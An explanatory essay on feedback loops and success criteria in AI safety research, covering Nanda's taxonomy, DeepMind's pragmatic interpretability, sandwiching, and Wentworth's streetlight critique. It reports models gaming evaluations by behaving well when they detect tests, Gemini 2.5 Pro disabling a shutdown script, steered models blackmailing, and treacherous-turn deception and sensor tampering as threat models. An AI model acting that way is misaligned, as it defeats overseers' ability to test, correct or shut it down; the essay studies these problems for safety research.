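# Feedback loops and success criteria in broad and targeted AI safety research

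## Broad and targeted safety research, and what counts as feedback

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including catastrophes from which humanity could not recover. Much of it concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so researchers have to choose where to start. In targeted, or threat-model-driven, research, they start with a threat model, which is a specific account of how an AI system could cause a catastrophe, and look for remedies. In broad, or generalist, research, they do work that they expect to help under many possible threat models.

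Whether her work is broad or targeted, a safety researcher is trying to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened, and she cannot apply a remedy and wait to see whether it happens anyway. She has to rely on indirect signals, some of which expose a mistake within hours, while others take decades or never come.

### Nanda's map of the field

Neel Nanda drew the distinction in *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* in December 2021, shortly after he joined the AI company Anthropic as an interpretability researcher. Nanda (2021) sorted alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, by researchers' reasons for doing it. His five groups were addressing threat models, agendas for building safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, his catch-all for the kind of powerful AI that matters here), "robustly good approaches", conceptual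 clarification, and building up the field.

Researchers in the threat-model group work with a specific catastrophe scenario in mind, and Nanda described three. An AGI might pursue large-scale goals that differ from ours and behave well only until it has enough power to take over (a "treacherous turn"). Developers might train influential systems on proxies that are easy to measure, as a government might pursue GDP instead of prosperity, until the economy depends on those systems and nobody can correct the proxies. Or many groups might acquire AGI at about the same time and fail to coordinate, and humanity might be harmed in the resulting conflict.

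Nanda calls broad research "robustly good approaches". The argument for it is that AGI will matter a great deal, but nobody knows how it will arrive or what will go wrong, and even a persuasive list of threat models probably leaves out an important one. A survey of AI researchers that Nanda cited supports this argument. On average, respondents rated its five threat models about equally plausible, though individual opinions were often polarised. Nanda's examples of broad work are interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network), robustness (getting systems to behave sensibly on inputs unlike their training data) and forecasting how AI will develop. He added that "robustly good" is a rough heuristic and that the downsides of such work could still outweigh its benefits.

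Targeted and broad research also rest on different kinds of argument. Targeted research relies on a threat model, a chain of reasoning that can fail if one step is false. The case for broad research consists of many rough arguments for the same conclusion, so no single error defeats it, but this also makes it harder to refute. A researcher with ten loose reasons for her project can lose three of them and carry on as before, whereas one who relies on a threat model knows which steps to check.

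Conceptual clarification, which Nanda called "de-confusion", fits neither description well. It tries to work out what words such as "intelligence", "agency" and "goal" mean when people apply them to AI. In *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, the long draft behind the overview, Nanda admitted that he had at first thought such work hard to direct and hard to give "real feedback loops". Successful cases changed his mind, and he found it helpful to compare the work to mathematics, where probability theory made a vague idea of uncertainty precise. Agendas for building safe AGI are closer to targeted research. Nanda thought the line between them blurry because both often aim at a particular threat model, though an agenda also involves a commitment to one path towards AGI. He has since marked the draft "extremely out of date". That is fair to its examples, which date from the period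 of GPT-3, but its way of dividing up the research has aged better.

In a companion post on threat models, Nanda argued that research on a technology that does not exist yet drifts easily, and that a specific story about the future gives it direction even when the researcher knows the story is flawed. Any specific story will be wrong somewhere, and Nanda warned that each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to be true. If a story needs four assumptions, and each has an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is about 41% (0.8 to the fourth power).

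His remedy was to reduce each threat model to a short list of assumptions. For power-seeking, the assumptions are roughly that the system outperforms the best humans at some important tasks, makes and carries out plans, understands what gaining power would do for it, and in some situations has an incentive to gain power against our wishes. Researchers could in principle find any of these to be false of a given system, whereas a general unease about AI gives them nothing comparable to check.

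Nanda treated the two kinds of research as regions of a spectrum, and interpretability shows why. A researcher can pursue it as broad research simply because she thinks understanding neural networks will help in most futures. But Nanda also gave it a targeted use. Training selects a network by its performance on the training data, but many different networks can perform equally well there, and some of them might pursue a goal that nobody intended. Looking inside may then be the only way to tell them apart. Two researchers could use the same tools for these two purposes, but the one with the targeted purpose has a definite test that her method can fail, namely whether it finds the unintended goal.

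### Four properties of a feedback loop

A feedback loop is the cycle of trying something, getting a signal about whether it worked, and adjusting. It needs a target, a way to compare the present state with it, and a way to make changes. How much a researcher learns from the loop depends on how soon the signal arrives, how accurately it reflects progress toward the target, how many resources each trial takes, and how clear the signal is.

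Delay is the time until a signal arrives. An archer sees where the arrow lands within a second or two, whereas a forecaster may wait years for a question to resolve. Longer delays leave time for fewer corrections. A team with two years to work can correct itself about a hundred times if each signal takes a week, but only twice if each takes a year.

Validity is the extent to which the signal tracks the real goal. *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (Raemon, 2023), an essay on how to practise thinking, illustrates this outside AI. Raemon, who designs forum software, wanted to reason better about confusing problems and practised on physics puzzles, aiming for 95% confidence in each answer. This set up three nested feedback loops. In the innermost, Raemon solved a puzzle, checked the answer and reflected on how to have solved it better. In a slower loop, Raemon checked whether the puzzles were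 going better overall, and in the slowest, whether the day job was going better. The puzzle answers gave quick, clear feedback but were only loosely related to the job. Progress at the job was the real goal, but it came late and was hard to separate from everything else that affects a career. Raemon thought existing methods of training people to think had the same problem, because their feedback loops were either short and reliable but off-target, or very long and noisy.

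Each trial takes money, computing power and staff time, and in safety research it can also be dangerous. The most direct test of whether an AGI is safe would be to release it, but a failed test could cause a catastrophe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) treats this as a special handicap of the field. In most domains, later research or the behaviour of real systems reveals undetected mistakes, but alignment lacks the safe feedback loops needed to correct them this way. Researchers therefore run their trials on substitutes, such as weaker models or artificial settings, which make the trials feasible but usually less valid.

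Clarity is whether anyone can recognise a failure when it happens. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts tasks where success means that a number goes up with ordinary empirical science and with conceptual research. He says that humanity has a good record of judging empirical science, whereas the main check on conceptual research is that people think about it. He considers this check comparatively weak, and he points out that humans disagree about which existing alignment research is any good. One failure he lists is "cluelessness", where the evaluator has the output but cannot tell what to make of it, so getting it sooner would not help her.

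Many quick trials can make up for noise in a test, but they do little for a test that measures the wrong thing. Suppose that one in ten candidate safety methods works, and that a test passes 90% of the methods that work and 30% of those that do not. A method that passes once has a 25% chance of working (odds of 1 to 9, multiplied by 3, become 1 to 3). If the test's errors are independent from one run to the next, a second pass raises the chance to 50% and a third to 75%. But if the test passes bad methods for a fixed reason, such as checking only behaviour that those methods also produce, later runs repeat the first result and the chance stays at 25% however many times the test is run.

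### Success criteria, checkpoints and conditions for stopping

A signal affects the research only if someone has decided how to respond to it. Three kinds of decision are easy to confuse. A success criterion is a result, stated in advance, that would mean the research had worked. A checkpoint is a set time when the team decides, based on the evidence so far, whether to continue, change or drop the project. A stopping condition is a result that ends the project.

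A team that wants to detect deception in AI models might set as its success criterion that its detector catches 95% of the models that a separate team has trained to deceive, with few false alarms. Its checkpoint might be a review after six months, and it might agree to stop if the detector does no better than chance by then. If the detector catches 70% at the review, the team has not succeeded but has no agreed reason to stop. It then has to judge whether the method is improving and whether it knows why the detector misses the other 30%. A team that quits whenever it misses a success criterion will abandon good directions early, but without a stopping condition it can explain away one disappointing review after another.

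Raemon's plan for a larger training programme has all of these elements in a looser form. Raemon planned to judge success by whether people who met a randomly assigned problem late in the programme did better on it than people who met the same problem early, and to include a control group that skipped the full programme. The first weeks of trials served as a checkpoint before any heavy investment. Raemon also intended to give up fairly quickly if the method was not working, but set no figure for deciding that, and this is the part of such a plan that is easiest to change later.

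### Why speed is a separate question

Both targeted and broad research include examples of fast and slow feedback. The speed of feedback therefore doesn't depend only on whether the research concerns future catastrophes or works on current systems.

A targeted question can have a quick test. In 2026 work for Anthropic's fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI systems acting as researchers could devise training methods and data that reduce specific alignment failures while largely preserving the model's general capability. Public benchmarks already measure these failures, which include deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Across ten failures, the strongest methods significantly reduced the one they targeted. The gains carried over to a held-back benchmark, to audits over several turns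 of conversation, and to models up to 4.7 times larger than the one in the experiments. For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers each had up to eight hours to develop methods, a very short feedback loop by the standards of safety research.

Deception by systems far more capable than today's is a different problem. In the treacherous-turn scenario, a deceptive system behaves well as long as its developers can correct it, so safe and dangerous systems would both produce clean test results. Chen and colleagues' held-out checks are evidence that their methods do more than fit a particular benchmark, but they are much weaker evidence about a system that could recognise all such checks and had reason to pass them.

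Broad research divides in the same way. In a standard robustness test, a researcher alters a picture of a panda too slightly for a person to notice, and the network classifies it as a gibbon with high confidence. Researchers can quickly count such errors over a set of pictures, and they need no theory of catastrophe to do so. Forecasting the arrival of AGI is also broad research, but a forecast cannot be fully checked until the predicted date. Nanda admired a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra whose median was about thirty years away.

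| | Quick test available | No quick test |
|---|---|---|
| **Targeted** | Reducing sycophancy in a present-day model, with public benchmarks as the measure | Preventing deception by systems far more capable than ours |
| **Broad** | Improving a network's score on a robustness benchmark | Forecasting when AGI will arrive |

Targeted and broad research both include theory and experiment. Nanda made this point about threat models, where one researcher may reason about how a risk would unfold while another builds concrete examples of the problem in real systems and tries out fixes. Researchers pursuing an agenda can likewise design a scheme on paper or implement it in the best systems available. In broad research, some forecasters reason from historical analogies and others measure how performance grows with model size.

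Targeted research has one advantage in principle, which is that a researcher can derive a success criterion from the threat model, because the model implies that certain things are true and that certain remedies should work. A better score on a robustness benchmark is a clear result, but without a threat model it is hard to say what would show whether it makes any catastrophe less likely. The advantage disappears when the threat model concerns behaviour that no current system can show.

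Raemon describes a disagreement in alignment over the value of fairly quick feedback from aligning or studying current systems, when the event that matters may never have happened before and may have to go right the first time. Some argue that short feedback loops select for better research, because people who test their ideas on today's models, using proxy tasks for the real goal if necessary, find out sooner which ideas fail. Critics argue that short loops pull researchers towards problems that are easy to measure and away from the ones that matter. Others hold that theory can also be checked quickly, since a theorist can look for a worst case that breaks a proposal without training a model.

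## The case for short feedback loops

The fullest recent case for short feedback loops comes from researchers who regret having worked without them. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains how the team now chooses its projects and judges whether they are working. Nanda made the same case for his team's change of course more bluntly in a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

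The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that represent another network's internal activity as a sum of a few features, ideally interpretable ones. It judged them mainly by how accurately they reproduced that activity, and by its own account it learned little in the first six months about whether they were useful. It concluded that researchers easily fool themselves. Nobody has a list of the concepts a network uses, so a researcher who finds a pattern that makes sense to her has nothing to check it against. The essay *My Research Process* assumes that many insights will be false by default and asks researchers to work at doubting them.

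Nanda adds that a true finding can still be useless. He therefore wants a test objective enough to expose false findings, and close enough to an important goal that passing it is evidence that the finding is useful.

### From a North Star to a proxy task

The team starts with a theory of change, an account of how the work would help AGI go well. They use it to pick a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would matter if they reached it. North Stars usually concern models that do not exist yet, so the team also needs a proxy task that stands in for the goal and can be measured on today's models.

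The main example comes from Anthropic, which ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's internal activity on two prompts, one implying a test and the other a real user. When the team subtracted the difference (a "steering vector") from the model's activity as it worked, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%.

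In this case, the theory of change is that developers need to know how well aligned a future model is. The North Star is to stop models from acting differently during tests, and the proxy task is to find and suppress this behaviour in a current model.

Before committing to a proxy task, the researchers ask whether a method's success on it would give them more reason to think the North Star was closer. For evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested), they say yes, because trying methods on the most test-aware model available is one of the best ways they know to predict what will work on later models. For the accuracy of a sparse autoencoder, they now say no, because nobody could say how small the error had to be to matter. The question is an easy check of validity, since a proxy task is informative only if a method that did nothing for the North Star would probably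 fail it.

A single threat model can lead to several North Stars. If the worry is an AI that schemes against its developers, one North Star is finding hidden goals in powerful systems and another is detecting when those systems lie. To study hidden goals, researchers can build a model organism by deliberately giving a model a flaw, then ask colleagues who don't know the flaw to find it. Google DeepMind praises one such experiment but notes that the investigators had a set of documents that included some of the suspicious ones used in training. They could therefore partly rely on clever searching instead of understanding the model.

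A prediction can also serve as a proxy task for research that aims at understanding. The team had earlier claimed that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply with them. Researchers can test this without agreeing on what it means to understand refusal.

Once they have a proxy task, the researchers try the simplest methods first. They change the prompt, read the model's written reasoning, apply a steering vector or train a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity). They turn to more elaborate methods only when these fail, because a method that takes an afternoon to try gives more information per hour than one that takes a month to build.

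The team followed this rule when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown. The model was solving maths problems and had been warned that it would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning and saw that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation. The explanation may not cover other models. The research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

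Another project the team supervised changed course often, even though its goal was clear. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every one of its training examples, without altering the data. They tried several methods that failed and several candidate datasets before they found that they could remove the parts of the model's internal activity that corresponded to unwanted concepts. Each time, they could tell from the proxy task that they had not finished.

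The remaining step is to look for flaws in the proxy itself. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that people optimise tends to stop tracking what they wanted. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write that they should lie. It could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss all strategic deception. The Sonnet result needs the same scrutiny, because the steering vector may have contained a concept related to misbehaviour and caused the 8% instead of revealing it. The team doubts this but says researchers have to check.

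*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly endorses the approach, criticizes the team for not explaining how a researcher would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking its North Star. This criticism seems fair, because the proxy task gives quick feedback on the method, but feedback on the proxy itself still depends largely on the researcher's judgement. When the best available proxy is very poor, the team usually advises waiting for more capable models, as it does for studying deception in future models that might reason in strings of numbers instead of words.

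### Practising on the models that exist

Ajeya Cotra argued for a similar approach in 2021. Her *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* proposed trying to align the strong models that already existed, and GPT-3 was the obvious one to practise on. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety work, presented the proposal as an answer to people who doubt that anyone can do good safety work without feedback loops.

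Cotra's example was health advice. GPT-3 had learned a lot about symptoms and remedies, perhaps enough to give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it tended to imitate a random internet user. Cotra wanted to know how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had succeeded. She saw this as a small version of the long-term problem of supervising systems more capable than any of us.

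She proposed getting feedback on it through "sandwiching". Researchers choose a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another. In writing code, for example, the model might fall between people who cannot program and expert engineers. The researchers train the model on the experts' feedback and record how well it does. Then they try to reach the same standard using only people who cannot program, with whatever tools and procedures help those people judge the model's work. They can score this attempt by comparing it with the experts' result, a standard the problem otherwise lacks.

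Cotra argued that engineering fields progress largely by building prototypes and improving them, and that alignment should do the same where it can. Researchers who practised on real models would meet serious problems while the models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe. She also expected that funders and reviewers could more easily tell whether a paper had made progress, which would help junior researchers get better guidance.

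Cotra conceded that her projects were not designed to expose a treacherous turn. She hoped that milder forms of treachery would appear first and that researchers could study those. There is some support for that hope. Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test, and Google DeepMind says that researchers had predicted such behaviour for years but saw only minor instances before 2025. Sandwiching is also limited because it needs experts who are better than the model. Without them, researchers have no trusted answers to check the model's work against. Cotra thought that techniques which had worked across several levels of human ability would probably keep working beyond the highest level. She may be right, but no sandwiching experiment can test this directly.

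### Two weeks to find something

Some projects begin with curiosity about an odd behaviour and no proxy task. The DeepMind team still wants such projects, but it asks researchers to start in a "robustly useful setting", one that looks promising from several points of view and does not depend on a single theory of change. Examples are models that reason at length before answering, and deception in models already in use. This is close to what Nanda called robustly good work in 2021, so the team's rules for exploration in effect give broad research a checkpoint.

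The checkpoint is a time-box, a period fixed in advance during which researchers may follow their curiosity. Every few days they ask what the main idea is and whether they have been sidetracked. At the end, ideally with someone from outside the project, they look for a proxy task that would show their insight is real. If they cannot find one, they should normally move on. They may extend the period once, again for a fixed time, but the team advises against a second extension. The team itself aims to get good evidence on whether a direction works within two weeks, and to drop the direction if it shows no promise.

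Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. Word by word, the two models mostly agreed. The large differences came at the start of certain sentences, particularly ones beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model was about to go back over its work. When the base model continued from that word, it backtracked fairly well, which suggested that training had taught the reasoning model when to backtrack more than how. They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

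The researchers chose the hybrid as their proxy task after they had their idea, which the team allows. A test designed to fit a finding is easier to pass than a success criterion set in advance, and the team admits that some such tasks offer many ways to cheat. Even so, the hybrid could have failed, which would have made the idea look much weaker. The team also wants findings to be validated by what a model does. Finding that a model blackmails more often when steered with a vector made from test-related prompts is stronger evidence than finding that a feature "seems to represent" evaluation awareness.

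The paper is less clear about how strict the time-box should be. In the main text, the team tells researchers not to extend it more than once without a proxy task. In its reply to critics, the team says researchers may treat the two weeks as a check-in and continue if they still have ideas or see progress. It also accepts longer periods for inherently slow work, such as designing new kinds of network. The strict rule would end promising projects much more often than the loose one.

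Under either version, researchers who drop an approach can keep the problem and try another approach for the next two weeks. *Lean Research*, an essay on running research projects, makes the same distinction, arguing that complaints about a lack of long-term research often confuse short-term aims with short-term execution. A team can work in small steps toward a distant aim.

The team gives particular weight to the possibility that AGI is only two to five years away. But it says it would want tight feedback loops even if AGI were twenty years off, because long-term progress generally breaks down into shorter steps. It grants that the most important discoveries might come from open-ended curiosity, and thinks some of the field should work that way. Its claim is about the next researcher to choose a project, who it thinks is more likely to persist too long than to give up too soon.

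### What an early failure saves

The team thanks machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt as one of the people who made these points before it did. In *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018), Steinhardt considered projects in which every step has to succeed. He used to start with the easy steps, then reach the hard one, find a fundamental obstacle and have to throw away most of his earlier work.

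His rule is to do first whatever gives the most information per unit of time. This is not always the hardest step, since a step may be hard only because it takes a long time. Suppose a project needs a 12-hour calculation with a 90% chance of success and an unfamiliar two-hour task with a 65% chance. Starting with the calculation saves two hours if it fails, which happens one time in ten, so it saves 12 minutes on average. Starting with the unfamiliar task saves 12 hours if it fails, which happens about one time in three, so it saves 4.2 hours on average.

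Other cases are closer. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* compares a 30-minute step that succeeds 90% of the time with a four-hour step that succeeds 40% of the time. Starting with the short step saves 24 minutes on average and starting with the long one saves 18, so the short step should go first. This assumes that a researcher learns of a failure only at the end of a step. If a failure is equally likely to be discovered at any moment, the steps should go in order of failure rate, highest first. The rate is ln(1/p)/T, where p is the chance of success and T is the time the step takes. It is about 0.21 an hour for the short step and 0.23 for the long one, so the long step should go first.

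Steinhardt thinks researchers do better when they look for an easy way to check whether a step is feasible before they carry it out. For example, someone who plans to build a large dataset and train a model on it can first download a few thousand examples and read some of them. Miranda (2026) gives similar advice under the name "vectoring", a term from Michael Bernstein. The researcher picks the one assumption that would make the project fail if it were false, tests it with the least work that will answer the question, and does everything else in the easiest way that works.

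That advice is hard to follow in safety research, because quick experiments often can't test the most important assumption. For the DeepMind team, that assumption is that the first truly dangerous systems will resemble today's language models. The team believes this, at least if AGI comes soon, and says that people who disagree should be less enthusiastic about nearly all empirical safety work. A two-week trial that shows a method fails on Gemini doesn't test whether Gemini was the right system to study.

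The evidence that short loops speed up research is mostly testimony. Steinhardt reports that he made little progress for over a year before he adopted his approach, and then finished a project every four months on average, though he made other changes too. The DeepMind team reports that it learned far more once it had proxy tasks. Neither had a comparison group, and researchers who change their methods after a bad year often do better regardless of what they change.

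### How many good directions a short trial can afford to miss

Short trials could make a team much more likely to find a good research direction. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each direction has a 5% chance of being good and that the team has 52 weeks. With two-week trials it can test 26 directions, and the chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.95^26, or about 74%. With half-year trials it can test only two, and the chance is about 10%.

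However, short trials can lead researchers to reject good directions, and these false negatives are the important errors here. If m is the share of good directions that researchers reject after a two-week trial, the chance of finding a good one in the year is 1 − (1 − 0.05(1 − m))^26.

| Share of good directions that a two-week trial rejects (m) | Chance of finding a good one in a year |
|---|---|
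| 0 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 0.75 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 12% |
| 0.92 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 6% |

On these numbers, short trials are better than half-year trials until m reaches about 0.92. The team gets thirteen times as many attempts, so it comes out ahead as long as each short trial is more than about a thirteenth as good at recognising a good direction.

The calculation assumes that the directions are independent, all have the same odds, and long trials never err. It also assumes that short trials never pass a bad direction. If they passed one bad direction in ten, the team would collect about two and a half false leads in the year, and following those up would take time. The independence assumption matters even more. Steinhardt recalls spending months on different approaches to a problem before he saw that they were all failing for the same reason. If the 26 trials are variations on five independent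 ideas, the chance of success is at most about 23%, even if no trial rejects a good direction.

Steinhardt also gives a reason to expect m to be high. Researchers who see one attempt fail tend to conclude that the approach does not work, though they may have tested only 0.1% of the ways to carry it out. Suppose a good direction works in one of every twenty versions. A team that tries one version in two weeks will reject the direction 95% of the time, which is past the break-even point. If it can try ten in that time, it will reject the direction about 60% of the time (0.95^10) and still come out well ahead. Simple methods, which let a team try more versions, help keep m down, as does Steinhardt's habit of asking why an attempt failed before abandoning the approach.

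The DeepMind team describes a project that a strict time-box might have ended. Researchers working with Lindsey began with the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is, and spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. They eventually found a direction in the model's internal activity that seemed to correspond to the character, and could then ask whether strengthening it made the model more resistant to jailbreaks. The team accepts that the project might have failed if the researchers had looked for proxy tasks from the start. It attributes the group's success to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, and doubts that most researchers have either.

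Trials may also reject some kinds of work more often than others. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of the DeepMind approach, argues that work on a model's internals takes a lot of resources and has to compete with simple methods that don't. Work then survives if it beats the simple methods, whether or not it produces any understanding. If that is right, m is higher for directions whose value lies in understanding.

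An average value of m could hide a much higher value for the most important directions. Suppose, as another illustration, that 4% of directions are modestly useful and short trials reject a fifth of them, while another 1% are very important and short trials reject 95% of those. A team that spends a year on two-week trials has a 57% chance of finding a modest success, compared with 8% for half-year trials. Its chance of finding an important one is 1.3%, compared with 2% for half-year trials. With short trials, the team would have a much better publication record but a slightly lower chance of finding what it most needed. The dispute over short feedback loops is therefore largely about the value of m for the directions that matter most. To measure it, someone would have to keep working on a sample of rejected directions long enough to see which ones succeeded.

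## The case that short feedback loops favour easy problems

Short trials do the most harm if they reject important directions more often than modest ones. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) that something like this has already happened across the field. He thinks most people in AI safety work on easy problems and neglect the ones that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives. He compares safety researchers to the drunk man in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Searching where it is easy to look, rather than where the answer is likely to be, is called the streetlight effect after this joke.

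He doesn't try to prove this. Most researchers have some reason why their own work is an exception, and he says that answering them all would take hundreds of pages. He links to earlier arguments, assumes the streetlighting is happening, and asks what could have caused it. The causes he proposes would lead a field to do easy work whether or not that work was worth doing, and he grants that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. Someone who accepts his explanation has good reason not to treat a research area's popularity as a sign of its importance, but still doesn't know which areas are important.

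### How funding selects for easy problems

Wentworth imagines two new researchers with similar training who each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge which is right. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she isn't making progress on it, and moves to AI governance. Bob has some results on toy problems and feels he is making progress, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him.

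Everyone in this story acts sensibly. Alice was getting nowhere, and if she had stayed, a funder would have been right to notice that she had produced nothing. But it is very hard to measure how much Bob's work improves humanity's chances, so his funders go by what he has produced, which is easy to measure. If funders everywhere do the same, most of the field ends up working on problems like Bob's.

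The DeepMind team's rules would also have led Alice to move on from her problem, probably sooner. Bob would have faced a stricter test than his funders set, because he would have had to explain why success on a toy problem brings an important goal closer. How well this requirement protects the field depends on whether anyone asks Bob for that explanation and how honestly he gives it.

Some invented numbers show how strong the selection can be. Suppose fifty researchers start on an easy problem and fifty on a hard one. Each year, a researcher has an 80% chance of producing something visible on the easy problem and a 10% chance on the hard one, and a funder renews only those who produce something. After one year, the expected number of researchers left is 40 on the easy problem and 5 on the hard one. After three years, the expected numbers are about 26 and 0.05 (50 × 0.8³ and 50 × 0.1³), and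 there is a 95% chance that nobody is left on the hard problem.

That calculation does not include the value of the work, so the same people survive however much a success on the hard problem is worth. With these odds, working on the hard problem has the higher expected value in any given year if a hard success is worth more than eight easy ones.

To see how much value this loses, suppose the funder fills every vacancy with another researcher on the easy problem, so that a hundred people are always at work. The table compares the total value produced under this policy with the total from keeping the original hundred in place for three years, using one easy success as the unit of value.

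| Value of one hard success | Keep all the original researchers | Renew only those with output, and refill with easy work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 | 207 |
| 8 | 240 | 240 |
| 20 | 420 | 307 |
| 50 | 870 | 473 |

A funder who renews funding only for people with output does well if hard successes are worth only twice as much as easy ones, but loses almost half the value if they are worth fifty times as much. She can't tell from the output she counts how much more the hard successes are worth.

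The calculation assumes that everyone on the hard problem is equally likely to succeed, and the result changes a good deal without that assumption. Suppose that five of the fifty have an 80% chance each year and the other 45 have about 2%, so that the average is still 10%. After three years, between two and three people are left on the hard problem, about fifty times as many as when everyone's chances were equal. Almost all of them are people who can make progress on it, so in this case the funder's policy finds the right people, though very few of them.

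Wentworth believes that such people exist. He says that once physicists understand the hard parts of alignment, they tend to see ways to approach them immediately, and that the work takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc. He blames the shortage on recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, which mostly attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He would instead recruit physicists and have them form a community largely separate from the present field. His evidence is his own experience, including a theory conference, ILIAD, where he met people who seemed to be making progress. A separate community would have less contact with the people most likely to doubt its results, and its members would still need a way to tell whether they were making progress or only felt that they were.

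The essay also describes selection among threat models. Wentworth imagines the head of an AI company who wants to win the race to AGI and needs a safety strategy. One prominent thinker tells him that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Another holds views that, on a generous reading, sometimes allow for racing. The company adopts those views, and the version that spreads among its staff is more favourable to racing than the thinker's own position ever was. If this happens in practice, it weakens one advantage of targeted research, because a success criterion derived from a threat model is only as good as the reasons for choosing that model.

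### Turning away from the hard part

Selection acts on people who have already tried a problem. Wentworth thinks many never get that far, and illustrates this with a third researcher, Carol, who also takes up ELK. She notices that a capable system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases nobody could then detect a problem, and researchers would lose both their way of testing solutions and their training signal. Carol briefly wonders whether anyone could solve ELK without relying on accurate sensors. Wentworth says this is the first time she has thought about the core of the problem. Within seconds she sees she has no idea where to start and goes back to something easier.

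Wentworth calls this "flinching away", and he thinks Carol comes up with her reasons afterwards. She may add an assumption that simplifies the problem and say the problem is impossible without it. She may say that the easier version is useful progress at the margin, or that it will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder version. Most often, he says, she doesn't think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

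Each of these could also be a good reason. Scientists often simplify a problem to make progress on it, and Cotra's plan to practise on existing models relies on the hope that easier versions will teach something about harder ones. Wentworth says that if someone who is flinching is argued out of one rationalisation, she will find another. That may be true, but it makes his explanation hard to test, because he can count any defence a researcher offers as another rationalisation. Her later work would be better evidence. If her simplified problem was a step towards the full one, she should eventually drop the simplifying assumption and try again.

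Wentworth mentions a workshop in which people had to plan complete solutions to levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* before making a move. As he understands it, they very reliably did what Carol does, adding an assumption and declaring the level impossible without it. Puzzle game designers make sure that each level has a solution, so those players were certainly wrong. ELK may have no solution in the worst case, so someone who calls it impossible without an added assumption could be right.

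Some of Wentworth's critics think that it was Alice who flinched. She was right that she had no traction after a few months, but that is weak evidence about the problem, and theoretical objections to ELK and debate don't rule out partial versions that work well enough in practice. Similarly, computer scientists know no fast method that exactly solves every case of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, but they have fast methods for restricted cases. Akbir Khan and colleagues kept working on debate despite the objections, and found that having more persuasive language models argue with each other led to more truthful answers. Wentworth might well call that a tangible output on an easy version of the problem. He and his critics disagree about whether results like this add up to a solution, and in the story of Alice and Bob he assumes that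 they don't.

### Problems that trial and error would miss

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (August 2022), Wentworth gave a deeper reason for distrusting quick feedback. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. If that works for alignment, he argues, we will probably survive, because people will fix the problems they can see. AI therefore kills us mostly in futures where this process fails, and researchers who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on those.

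Two ways iterative design could fail were already familiar. AI capabilities might jump so suddenly that developers have to get the design right the first time, or a system might deceive them, as in the treacherous turn. Wentworth's essay is mostly about more ordinary failures.

One risk Wentworth describes is that training hides a problem instead of fixing it. He gives the example of a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the dashboard improves, but customers have the same trouble as before. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its outputs, works in much the same way. It fixes some problems, but it also favours bad behaviour that raters systematically overlook. This can happen whenever raters make consistent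 mistakes, even if the model isn't clever or deceptive.

Another problem is that nobody asks the right question. In one of his examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works perfectly, and the plans spread before anyone thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Tests of the generator as a power source would have given quick, accurate and reassuring results without revealing that danger.

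Asking an AI what to worry about helps only if the person can judge the answer. For example, a medieval lord who has never seen gunpowder might watch a stranger prepare some. One AI adviser tells him that the powder will explode, and another tells him that it is part of a ritual for seeing distant places. He doesn't know enough to tell which is right, even if the two debate it. This helps to explain why Wentworth expects so little from Bob's work on debate. Wentworth sees a similar difficulty in choosing human experts. People outside a field can't easily tell its good practitioners from its bad ones, and funders of alignment research are often in that position.

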